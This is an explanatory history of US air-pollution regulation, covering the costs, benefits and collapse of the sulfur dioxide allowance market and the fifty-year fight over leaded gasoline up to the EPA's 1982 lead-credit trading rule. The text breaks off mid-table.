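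Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, tried to isolate the effect of trading. They studied 761 older coal-fired units in 2002, the third year of Phase II, before utilities began preparing for stricter rules. They built a statistical model of how owners comply, based on owners' choices about coal and scrubbers. They then estimated what these units would have spent if each had faced the same emission-rate limit and their total emissions had been the same.

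Trading saved about $200 million in 2002. This is a lower bound, because it leaves out the gains from banking and because the units were still using up banked allowances, so they faced a looser limit than they would later. But it is far below the $784 million to $1.9 billion a year that earlier studies had predicted for Phase II. One of those studies found that utilities spent slightly more in 1995 and 1996 than they would have under a uniform limit. They had little experience with the market, and some did not know whether state regulators would let them pass the cost of allowances on to customers.

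### Cleaner air and slow-healing lakes

Before the law passed, some economists expected its benefits to about equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year. Even the lowest estimate of benefits is at least 30 times a cost estimate near the top of the range. Almost none of the benefit comes from effects on lakes and forests.

Sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate particles in the air, and those smaller than 2.5 micrometers across get deep into people's lungs. Fewer early deaths account for $50 billion to $100 billion of the yearly benefits, and less illness for another $3 billion to $7 billion. Clearer views are worth $4 billion to $6 billion, and healthier ecosystems about $0.5 billion. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason". They attribute more than 95 percent of the benefits to human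 health, although the items in their table suggest a share slightly above 90 percent.

These totals depend heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. Chan, Chupp and colleagues use $6 million. At that value, $50 billion to $100 billion would correspond to about 8,000 to 17,000 deaths prevented each year.

In October 1990 Senator George Mitchell told his colleagues that sulfates might be causing as many as 50,000 premature deaths a year, so Schmalensee and Stavins overstate the case when they call the health benefits completely unanticipated. The epidemiological evidence was much weaker then than it became over the following decade, and the administration set its target for cuts mainly by looking at costs, without taking these deaths into account. Chan, Stavins and colleagues think policymakers might have chosen a lower cap if they had known how cheap the cuts would be and how many people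 they would protect.

The remaining pollution was still harmful in 2002, when the program was working as Congress had designed it. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate that trading added $2.1 billion that year to the health damage from the program's plants, or 1.8 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $117 billion.

The lakes recovered much more slowly than people had hoped. When acid enters soil, it washes out the calcium and magnesium that neutralize it and releases aluminum, which is toxic to fish and trees. After the rain becomes cleaner, the soil regains calcium and magnesium only as the rock beneath it slowly weathers, and until then, water can still be acidic when it reaches the lakes. At Hubbard Brook, where Likens had collected his first samples, researchers found that acid rain had removed about half of the calcium from the soil. By the early 2000s, 41 percent of lakes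 in the Adirondack Mountains of New York and nearly 15 percent of those in New England were still acidic. The EPA expected sensitive forests to take decades to recover.

Those figures describe an early stage. Power plants emitted more than 10 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 2004 and have since cut that by more than 90 percent. The value of ecosystem recovery is also in dispute. At least one study found that the estimated value of the Adirondacks' recovery alone justified the cost of the whole program.

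### Failing the acid test?

Curtis Moore, Republican counsel to the Senate's environment committee from 1978 to 1989, was one of the program's harshest critics. In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments: Failing the Acid Test* (2004), he argued that the program had done little for the environment, caused deaths by allowing some plants to pollute more, and discouraged better technology. He also argued that it was cheap only because it required so little.

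Moore's evidence on the environment was mixed. He pointed out that emissions in 2001 were 1.65 million tons above the Phase II cap, but utilities were using banked allowances, each representing a ton not emitted in an earlier year. He also noted that visibility in national parks had not improved during the 1990s, and that the sulfate concentration in rain at Shenandoah National Park in Virginia fell by only 1.4 percent between 1994 and 2001. By his own figures, however, total sulfate reaching the ground fell by about 20 percent there and by 27 percent at one site in the Great Smoky Mountains. Chan, Stavins and colleagues cite a 2005 federal assessment that found a significant reduction in acid rain in the Northeast. Moore was right about the lakes, though their slow recovery was partly due to acid that had fallen before 1990.

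Moore's most serious charge was that trading killed people. According to a consultants' report he cited, 252 of 600 power plants had increased their emissions since 1990. The report associated emissions from 41 plants with 4,800 to 5,600 premature deaths in 2001, and Moore wrongly attributed these deaths to the increases that trading allowed. The figure covers everything the 41 plants emitted, most of which they could have emitted without buying any allowances, and some of the plants had cut their emissions by up to 15 percent.

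Chan, Chupp and colleagues ran a better test by comparing actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which every unit in the program emitted only what its own allowances permitted, including any banked ones it used that year. They then traced how the pollution would have spread and how many people would have breathed it. Health damage was $2.1 billion higher with trading, because plants in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi tended to sell allowances to plants in the Midwest and East. This amounts to a few hundred deaths a year. Moore was right that trading harmed people, though he exaggerated the harm more than tenfold.

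The result also depends on what trading is compared with. The researchers found that health damage was $170 million lower with trading than with a uniform limit on the 761 older units. Schmalensee and Stavins mention making each allowance cover fewer tons where pollution does more harm as a possible remedy. In the two-plant example, the plant near the city might then have to surrender two allowances for every ton.

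Moore also feared "hot spots", places where bought allowances would concentrate pollution. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no significant ones appeared. EPA (2025) compared coal plants in 2009 and 2024 and found none with a large increase in sulfur dioxide, while the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania cut its emissions by more than 105,000 tons a year. That comparison is weak evidence about the effects of trading, however, because most of those years came after the market had collapsed.

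Moore reasonably pointed out that economists usually compared actual costs with a forecast from 1990. An earlier forecast, made in 1987 for a similar bill, had predicted $190 to $430 per ton for the first stage of cuts, and Moore put the actual figure at $284. The program was therefore cheaper than some people had expected, but not cheaper than everyone had. He added that if anything had saved money it was "almost certainly the cap, not trading", because small cuts are cheap. Chan, Chupp and colleagues held total emissions constant and still found savings of $200 million, which refutes the strongest version of this claim, that trading saved nothing. Their estimate does support a weaker version, because trading saved less than its advocates had predicted.

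The argument about technology is harder to settle. Moore's favorite example was a method of turning coal into gas before burning it, which can remove almost all the sulfur and much of the other pollution. Only two US power plants that sold electricity used it, and neither had been built because of the program. Congress had set aside 300,000 bonus allowances for renewable energy and conservation, but utilities had earned fewer than 50,000 of them by late 2002. Schmalensee and Stavins cite evidence that trading encouraged innovation in equipment and in how utilities ran their plants. Moore would call this the wrong kind of innovation, since it made sulfur cuts cheaper without reducing anything else. But a market in sulfur allowances rewards only sulfur cuts, and a conventional rule about sulfur would have had the same limitation.

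Moore's best argument is that the cap was too high. In 1982, the scientist Orie Loucks told a Senate committee that protecting the most sensitive lakes might require cutting acid deposition by 75 percent. Moore calculated that this meant emissions of about 4 million tons a year in the East, less than half of what the 1990 law allowed nationally. The slow recovery of the lakes and later evidence about human health support his argument, which is an objection to the cap Congress chose, not to letting utilities trade.

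### How the market collapsed

By the late 1990s regulators widely recognized that sulfur dioxide emissions would have to fall further to protect people's health. The EPA could not lower the cap, because Congress had written it into the law and given the agency no power to adjust it. President George W. Bush proposed a bill to lower it in 2002, but the bill died in committee in March 2005.

Two months later the EPA tried to achieve the same result using other parts of the Clean Air Act. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule required power plants in much of the eastern United States to surrender three allowances for each ton instead of one. Utilities could use banked allowances under the new rule, so those allowances became more valuable. The price reached $690 in the EPA's *2005 SO2 Allowance Auction* and passed $1,200 on the open market later that year. Hurricanes and damaged railroad tracks also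 raised the price by interrupting supplies of natural gas and low-sulfur coal.

North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued over the rule in 2006. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that stop other states from meeting air quality standards. The states argued that unlimited trading could not guarantee this, because a plant upwind of North Carolina could buy allowances and keep polluting. In July 2008 a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in one day.

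The court later let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it. The replacement, completed in 2011, gave each state its own cap and allowed only limited trading between states. Utilities could not use the old allowances to meet these limits, so the allowances became almost worthless. They sold for $36.20 in the EPA's *2010 SO2 Allowance Auction*, $2.00 in its *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* and $0.56 in 2012.

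The market's collapse hurt anyone who had invested in allowances, and Schmalensee and Stavins worry that it will make companies less willing to trust such markets. But emissions kept falling, because stricter rules replaced the old cap as the effective limit and utilities burned less coal. According to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025), sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants fell 88 percent, from 5.17 million tons in 2010 to 0.60 million in 2024. More than half of the total decline since 1990 came after utilities had met the 1990 law's cap.

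### Emissions and rules in 2025 and 2026

The original program still exists. Owners must surrender an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide emitted, and the inflation-adjusted fine for falling short is $5,200 a ton for 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). But there are so many spare allowances that hardly anyone wants to buy one. A single bidder bought all 250,000 in EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* for a cent each, and nobody bid in EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction*.

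Sulfur dioxide emissions have begun to rise again. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that coal-fired plants emitted about 705,000 tons in 2025, up from 597,000 in 2024. The 18 percent increase was among the largest in at least 25 years, though emissions were still less than 5 percent of their 1990 level. The increase may be slightly overstated, because one Texas plant reported a rise of about 12,500 tons that its owner blames on a broken monitor and on EPA rules for filling in missing data. Without that plant, the increase would be about 16 percent.

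Most of the rise came from a 13 percent increase in coal-fired generation. E&E News' *Coal is booming. Here's what it means for climate pollution* attributes most of that increase to a cold winter and higher natural gas prices. Experts Reilly interviewed also point to growing demand for electricity, including from data centers. President Trump has ordered some coal plants to stay open past their planned retirement dates, and he and his allies in Congress argue that the country needs coal power to stay ahead in AI.

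Looser pollution rules may also have contributed. In 2025 Trump exempted 71 plants from the Biden administration's tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants, and the EPA repealed those limits in February 2026. Amanda Levin of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, found that sulfur dioxide emissions grew disproportionately at the exempted plants. The EPA replied that the mercury limits had "little or nothing to do" with sulfur dioxide. Levin's finding doesn't prove that the exemptions caused the increase, because plants that planned to run more may have been more likely to request exemptions.

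By March 2026 the EPA had also begun repealing a plan to reduce smog that drifts across state lines and had asked a federal court to strike down a stricter standard for fine particles. It had stopped publishing its quarterly spreadsheet of each plant's emissions, so Reilly's colleagues had to extract the numbers from a government database with help from a former EPA employee. Sorg (2026), in *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*, reports a dispute over greenhouse gas limits, which could also affect how much coal utilities burn.

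The increase may be brief. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reports that the power industry is on track to emit less carbon dioxide in 2026 despite record demand for electricity, and burning less coal usually means less sulfur dioxide too. If sulfur dioxide emissions keep rising, the 1990 law will not stop them for a long time, because its cap of 8.95 million tons is more than 12 times what coal plants emitted in 2025.

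## Why early warnings about leaded gasoline went unheeded for fifty years

Scientists warned the US government about leaded gasoline in 1922, before it went on sale. The government did not issue a rule cutting lead in gasoline to protect public health until 1973. Lead was already well known to be poisonous in 1922, so ignorance of its effects cannot explain the delay.

### Engine knock and the choice of lead

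A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and ignites it with a spark. Higher compression gets more work from the fuel, but too much makes the mixture burn many times faster than it should, which causes knock, wastes power and can damage the engine. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors (GM), estimated that cars used only about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline. Knock prevented engineers from raising the compression to improve on that.

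In December 1921, Kettering's laboratory discovered that 2 to 4 grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline suppressed knock. According to Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, the laboratory had already found a better additive, but a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive under a name that did not mention lead. The chemical company DuPont, which owned part of GM, also manufactured the additive.

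Midgley knew that ethanol also worked. In October 1921 he drove a car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol, and praised the fuel to colleagues there. By 1925 two dozen other industrial countries routinely used such blends. Yet that April, with GM now invested in lead, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that worked.

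That was false, but it is less clear whether ethanol could have competed on price. Midgley had put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at $2 a gallon, while Ford, GM's main rival, reported a cost of 10 to 20 cents for alcohol in 1925. In the 1930s about 2,000 filling stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol for the same price as leaded gasoline. Agrol cost dealers an extra penny to handle, and the plant that made it had closed by 1939. The test was unfair because Ethyl refused to supply its additive to dealers who put alcohol in their other fuels. Ethanol was probably a workable substitute that cost somewhat more and would have earned GM and its partners much less.

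### The warnings of 1922 to 1925

In 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. That December the surgeon general, Hugh Cumming, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered the danger, since tiny daily doses of lead build up in the body. Thomas Midgley, a GM engineer, replied that the company had given the matter "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that nobody could detect lead in an average street. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923.

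The Public Health Service had no money to study the health effects of leaded gasoline, so the Bureau of Mines did the research and GM paid for it. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's collection, reports that the bureau had to submit drafts to the Ethyl company for "comments, criticism and approval", and that its staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in internal letters. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had turned down GM's invitation to study the additive because he wanted more independence.

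In October 1924 workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within days and about 35 others had severe symptoms. At least six men had already died at two other plants. At a press conference Midgley poured the liquid over his hands to show it was safe, although, according to The Nation's *Timeline*, he had gone to Miami the year before to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines then announced that the danger of lead accumulating in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages where lead dust could not collect.

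The deaths made the front pages, but they drew attention to the wrong danger. The workers had inhaled concentrated vapor, but gasoline contained only about one part of the additive in a thousand. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* explains that Henderson confused the two at first and told reporters that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "mania" among passersby. The companies could answer by pointing to thousands of filling stations where nobody had shown such symptoms. The bans were also fragile. In a letter that February, Henderson (1925) noted that New York's Public Health Council had already virtually approved sales again.

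Henderson's later warning was much more accurate. In a speech on April 21, 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded gasoline would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

### The 1925 conference

Cumming invited industry, labor and public health experts to Washington on May 20, 1925. He opened by telling them that no federal law allowed his agency to stop shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Only states and cities could restrict it. Kettering conceded that alcohol prevented knock, but said this did not help with the great volume of ordinary gasoline. Nobody asked him why refiners could not blend the two. The organizers had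 planned to spend several days on the subject and hear about alternatives, but ended the conference after one day.

Much of the argument was about whether the industry had to prove the additive safe or its critics had to prove it harmful. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the industry should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought only prolonged study could justify calling it safe. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that any poisonings would have shown up during 27 months of sales. Few people knew that Ethyl was paying him as a consultant. His argument was weak in any case, because a poison that accumulates over many years may cause no obvious illness in the first 27 months.

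Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and studied 252 people, including garage workers and drivers. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, one member relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that lead would build up like this only in a fairly new engine. Independent scientists who measured city air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had expected.

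In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at present. Edsall was among those who signed the report, according to U.S. Public Health Service records. But the committee warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and it asked for public money to continue the research, which Congress never provided. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum concentration of tetraethyl lead, and Ethyl quickly agreed to it, which reduced the pressure for binding rules.

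Leaded gasoline went back on sale, and within a decade most American gasoline contained lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop calling leaded gasoline dangerous.

### How research kept the question closed

For the next forty years, scientists paid by the industry did nearly all the research on leaded gasoline. The most important was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who ran a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, DuPont and GM had founded with a gift of $130,000. He argued that lead was naturally present in the human body, that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults. He thought the public was far below that level.

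Kehoe's early evidence came from comparing men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men at the same plant. He found lead in both groups and inferred that some lead in the body was normal and harmless. But the second group was breathing the plant's air too. Suppose everyone has a natural amount of lead n and an amount c from shared pollution, and the men who handle the additive have an extra amount w. The comparison gives

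(n + c + w) − (n + c) = w

so the shared pollution cancels out, however large it is. Kehoe eventually accepted this criticism and looked for unexposed people in a remote farming village outside Mexico City. They had lead in their bodies as well, and he took this as proof that it was natural. He had no way of telling n from c.

The industry also pressured people who disagreed. In 1943 Randolph Byers reported behavior problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Lead companies offered to fund his research and, when he declined, threatened to sue him.

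The government shares the blame, since Cumming had said in 1925 that the Public Health Service had a duty to investigate such dangers. In 1959 the agency approved Ethyl's request to put more lead in gasoline, though it regretted that nobody had done the studies the 1926 committee wanted.

### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. He had been trying to calculate the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, since uranium decays into lead at a known rate, but lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples. He developed extremely strict methods for keeping it out, dated the Earth at about 4.5 billion years, and then asked where the stray lead was coming from.

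In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He insisted on distinguishing "typical" levels, found in people today, from "natural" levels, which existed before people began to pollute. Later work supported him. In the Greenland ice sheet, he and his colleagues found far more lead in recent layers than in deeper ones from before the Industrial Revolution. They estimated that modern people carried roughly 600 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. In the equation above, c was therefore hundreds of times larger than n, and Kehoe's Mexican farmers had been exposed to lead pollution too.

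Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and called him "woefully ignorant", but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish his argument. Patterson soon lost his research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked his department to fire him. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edmund Muskie. Kehoe said that lead in gasoline posed no danger to the public. Patterson replied a week later that the body responds to lead on a continuum, with severe poisoning at one end and no sharp threshold below which lead has no effect.

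Patterson had shown that typical levels of lead were not natural, but not that they made people ill. Regulators had to decide before there was strong evidence that they did. Some of that evidence came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman published a study of more than 2,000 children that linked higher lead in their baby teeth to lower IQ.

### Catalytic converters and the two rules of 1973

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new EPA the power to control or ban fuel additives, a power Cumming had lacked. It also required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel by 90 percent. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, decided to meet these limits with catalytic converters, which use platinum to turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the platinum, so GM, which had helped introduce leaded gasoline, now needed unleaded gasoline for its cars.

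The EPA responded with two separate rules:

| | Converter rule | Health rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final version | January 10, 1973 | November 28, 1973 |
| Legal test | The additive would significantly impair emission controls | The additive's emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare" |
| Requirement | Filling stations must offer lead-free gasoline for cars with converters | Refiners must cut lead in stages to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon of all their gasoline |

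The average gallon of gasoline then contained about 2.2 grams of lead. The converter rule alone would have reduced this gradually, as drivers replaced their old cars. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, explain why they and others at the EPA wanted a health rule as well. A health rule would work faster, and it would still apply if someone invented an emission control that tolerated lead. It might also encourage action in countries that did not require converters.

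Bridbord and Hanson had drafted the health rule as new employees in their first full-time jobs, because nobody else was available. A lobbyist for an additive manufacturer offered Hanson a much better-paid job. During the oil embargo of 1973, senior executives told Bridbord and Hanson that removing lead was politically impossible, since refiners would need more crude oil to make gasoline that didn't knock. The EPA estimated the extra oil at 30,000 barrels a day, while an industry advertisement put it at a million. The agency was still deliberating when the Natural Resources Defense Council persuaded a federal court to order a decision within 30 days.

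### *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*

Ethyl and other companies sued to block the health rule. In December 1974 two of three appeals judges agreed with them, ruling that the EPA had to show that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard (*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The full court reheard the case and reversed that decision by five votes to four in March 1976. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who had dissented the first time, wrote the majority opinion (*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, D.C. Circuit, 1976).

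The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. Danger means a threat, and a law against threats is meant to let officials act before anyone gets hurt. The court accepted the EPA's interpretation of the phrase as "a significant risk of harm".

Ethyl's fallback was that harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected that too, because danger depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The court used no symbols, but if p is the probability of a harm and H its severity, its rule amounts to allowing regulation when

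p × H ≥ k

where k is some minimum level of danger. If one harm is ten times as bad as another, a tenth of the probability is enough to justify acting. The court gave no value for k, but held that a significant risk of widespread lead poisoning was above it.

Ethyl also wanted the EPA to consider lead from gasoline by itself. Wright supposed that a person had a blood lead level of 30 micrograms from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be a definite threat to health. On Ethyl's reading, nobody could regulate either source. Wright rejected that reading, so the EPA could consider the total and reduce the part that was easiest to control.

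The court gave several reasons for not waiting for complete proof. Cars had been emitting lead at then-current rates for only 15 to 20 years, so the effects of a lifetime's exposure had not yet appeared. Scientists could find no unexposed population for comparison, could not easily separate gasoline from other sources of lead, and could not ethically expose people to lead as an experiment. By the time they were certain, it would be too late to prevent the harm. The EPA still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses", and had to give a rational account of the evidence. But the ruling only permitted regulation of lead. Wright wrote that the court might equally have upheld a decision not to regulate it.

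Wilkey's dissent in *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which two other judges joined, called the distinction between actual and potential harm an illusion. He argued that because Americans had used leaded gasoline for 50 years, the only convincing proof of danger would be harm that had already happened. In his view, all true risk assessment rests on facts, and an official who goes beyond them is speculating. He also accused the EPA of relying on studies that arrived weeks before the final rule, too late for outsiders to criticize them. Every other federal agency that had commented on the EPA's earlier health reports had found the evidence inadequate.

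The complaint about late studies has some merit, because several of the main studies of city children reached the EPA only in October and November 1973. The majority replied that the companies had been able to see the new research. Wilkey's argument from 50 years of use without recorded harm is much weaker, because so few independent scientists had looked for harm. For most of that time the industry had paid for nearly all the research, and its chief scientist had treated pollution as natural.

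A letter that Wilkey quoted also suggests how much the converters mattered. In it, a senior federal health official complained that the EPA had already decided to remove lead on other grounds and now wanted to know whether a danger to health "could be invoked" to speed up the removal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, but the EPA did not begin enforcing the health limits until 1979.

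## How lead was taken out of gasoline

In October 1979, the EPA began enforcing health limits on the average lead content of each refinery's gasoline. The average covered all the gasoline a refinery made over three months, leaded and unleaded together. For large refineries, the limit was 0.5 grams per gallon, although they could average 0.8 for the first year if they made 6 percent more unleaded gasoline than the year before. As Newell and Rogers (2003) explain in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, counting unleaded gasoline in the average deliberately encouraged refiners to make more of it, since every unleaded gallon brought the average down.

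In 1970, Americans used about 89 billion gallons of gasoline, each containing roughly 2.2 grams of lead, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (2026). That works out to about two pounds of lead per person.

Without lead, refiners needed other ways to raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knock. They could buy other additives, but they eventually replaced most of the lost octane by processing the gasoline further, which took equipment that many small refineries lacked. In 1977 Congress gave small refineries, about 60 percent of the total, until October 1982 to meet the main limit on lead. Until then, the smallest could average 2.65 grams of lead per gallon, more than a typical gallon had contained before any limits.

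### The attempt to relax the limits

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits. A task force under Vice President George Bush, who later signed the acid rain law as president, proposed to relax or eliminate them, according to The Nation. Companies that made lead additives argued that the limits were unnecessary because leaded gasoline would disappear anyway as drivers replaced old cars. Small refiners said they could not meet the 1982 deadline. In February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on loosening the limit for small refiners or for everyone, and proposed to suspend the small refiners' deadline indefinitely.

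This was one of several such attempts. The Environmental Defense Fund (2011) counts three by industries that profited from tetraethyl lead, in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The 1982 attempt had the best prospects, because the president wanted less regulation. According to *Leading the Charge*, Loeb's history of the episode, all sides expected him to cut the program back. Instead, the EPA tightened the limits that October.

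All 60 independent health professionals and all 32 state and local governments that wrote to the EPA opposed loosening the limit, according to *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), the D.C. Circuit's ruling in a lawsuit over the final rule. But Jerome Cole of the Lead Industries Association told *The New York Times* in August 1982 that there was "no scientific reason for not relaxing regulations", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry statements against regulation. By then a national survey had made that claim very hard to defend.

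### The national blood-lead survey

Between February 1976 and February 1980, government researchers carried out the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey on a representative sample of Americans. According to LEAD Action News, the survey covered 27,801 people, and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tested the blood of 9,933 of them for lead.

Robert Kehoe had looked for people with no exposure to lead pollution and found none. The new survey could work without them because exposure changed while it was under way. The CDC reported that the average blood lead level fell 37 percent over four years, from 15.8 micrograms per deciliter to 10.0. Over the same period, the amount of lead that refiners used every six months fell from 105,000 tons to 50,000.

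Lead in blood and lead in gasoline could have fallen together without one causing the other, so the researchers looked for other explanations. Vernon Houk of the CDC told the EPA that the drop in blood lead was not due to chance, laboratory error, or differences in the age, sex, race, income or location of the people sampled. Americans drive more in summer, and lead in blood rose every summer along with lead in gasoline. Exposure to lead in paint and food, the other main sources, stays about the same all year. Soil samples were also consistent with gasoline as the source, with two to three times as much lead in the front yards of city homes as in the back yards.

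Lead from different mines contains different proportions of isotopes. In an experiment in Italy, researchers used this difference to trace lead from gasoline sold around Turin into the blood of people who lived there. They concluded that gasoline supplied about 30 percent of the lead in residents' blood. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) put the share at about half for the United States in the 1970s. The exact share was uncertain, but on either estimate gasoline was a major source of the lead in people's blood.

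The survey also found that 1.9 percent of people between six months and 74 years old had 30 micrograms or more, the level at which the CDC then recommended follow-up tests for children. *National Estimates of Blood Lead Levels* (Mahaffey, Annest and colleagues, 1982) reported that the figure was 4 percent among children and 10 percent among Black children in rural areas, so lead was not only a problem for cities. The paper was published on September 2, 1982, just as the EPA was deciding on its final rule. By current standards, almost every child had too much lead. Nearly 80 percent of children under six had more than 10 micrograms, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025), and US health officials now act at 3.5.

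The EPA's health limits can't have caused most of the fall in blood lead, because the agency enforced them only in the survey's last few months. New cars that needed unleaded gasoline probably contributed more. But the argument in 1982 relied only on the fact that blood lead fell when refiners used less lead, whatever their reason for using less.

### Why some refiners changed sides

Oil companies had opposed regulation of lead in gasoline since the 1920s, and most of the industry at first supported Reagan's plan to deregulate it. Loeb gives two reasons why refiners abandoned that position just when they were about to win. The public was squarely against deregulation, and some refiners had already paid for the equipment to make unleaded gasoline.

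A few refiners had started investing very early. In 1971, before the EPA had set any deadline, Cities Service announced that it would build a large reformer, a unit that raises octane, at its Louisiana refinery (Gorman and Solomon 2002, *The Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*). Such companies had little to gain from looser limits, which would let their rivals keep using cheap lead without buying the equipment. Several large refiners concluded that it was in their interest to keep the limits and end the exemptions for small refineries.

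Federal controls on oil prices and supplies had favored small refineries, and the number of US refineries grew from 268 in 1973 to 324 in 1981. Reagan removed the controls in 1981, so small refiners were losing one form of special treatment while asking to keep another.

When 13 small refiners sued to overturn the final rule, Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon filed a joint brief defending it, on the same side as the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund. Public opinion hardly explains why large oil companies defended the limits in court, though it might explain why they stopped attacking them.

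The administration still had to keep its promise of regulatory relief. EPA analysts had earlier suggested letting refineries trade the right to use lead, but the idea attracted little support. Trading now solved a political problem because small refineries that couldn't afford new equipment could buy credits, large ones could earn money from their investments, and the White House could call the result a market-based reform. Loeb notes that people had promoted emissions trading as a way to relax regulation, not to justify more of it. In his view, trading mattered more for the agreement it made possible than for the money it saved.

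### From all gasoline to leaded gasoline

In August 1982 the EPA proposed a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, with a looser limit of 2.5 grams for small refineries. The final rule in October applied the 1.1-gram limit to all refineries, after a short delay for small ones. The agency had decided that a permanent exemption would subsidize refiners that could not otherwise compete, and would most benefit those that had put off investing.

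The new limit sounds looser than the old 0.5 grams, but the two numbers measure different things. Let s be the share of a refinery's gasoline that is leaded. If the average over all gasoline is 0.5 grams, the refinery can put

0.5 / s

grams of lead in each leaded gallon. In 1982 slightly less than half of American gasoline was leaded, so this came to about 1.1 grams, and the new rule made no immediate difference to the total. But s was shrinking every year as old cars went to the scrapyard. Once only a fifth of gasoline was leaded, the old rule would have allowed 2.5 grams in each leaded gallon. Refiners could have gone on using just as much lead, in fewer and dirtier gallons.

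The old rule had been useful when unleaded gasoline was new and the EPA wanted refiners to make more of it, but by 1982 unleaded gasoline was well established. The EPA estimated that refiners would use 38.8 billion grams of lead in 1990 under the old limit and 16.2 billion under the new one, or 58 percent less. Keeping a looser limit for small refineries would have raised the second figure to 20 billion.

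The change also helps explain why the large refiners could accept the rule. It required almost nothing new of them in 1982, while their smaller competitors had to buy equipment or credits.

In January 1983 the D.C. Circuit upheld the limit of 1.1 grams. It struck down a temporary limit of 1.9 grams for small refineries because the EPA had not given them proper notice and, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's 1983 summary, had little evidence that an untested market in credits would develop fast enough to help them comply. None of the three judges dissented, though one of them, Wilkey, had dissented in 1976 from the ruling that let the EPA act on a risk of harm. The court now found "compelling evidence" that lead from gasoline was poisoning young children, enough to justify banning it entirely. But it criticized the EPA for failing to explain, on health grounds, why it had chosen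 1.1 grams.

### How refineries traded lead credits

A refinery received credits according to how much leaded gasoline it made. Kerr and Maré (1998), in *Transaction Costs and Tradable Permit Markets*, give the example of a refinery that made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline in a quarter and so received credits for 110 million grams of lead. Suppose one refinery of this size has modern equipment and needs only 0.8 grams of lead per gallon, while another has older equipment and needs 1.4.

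| | First refinery | Second refinery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
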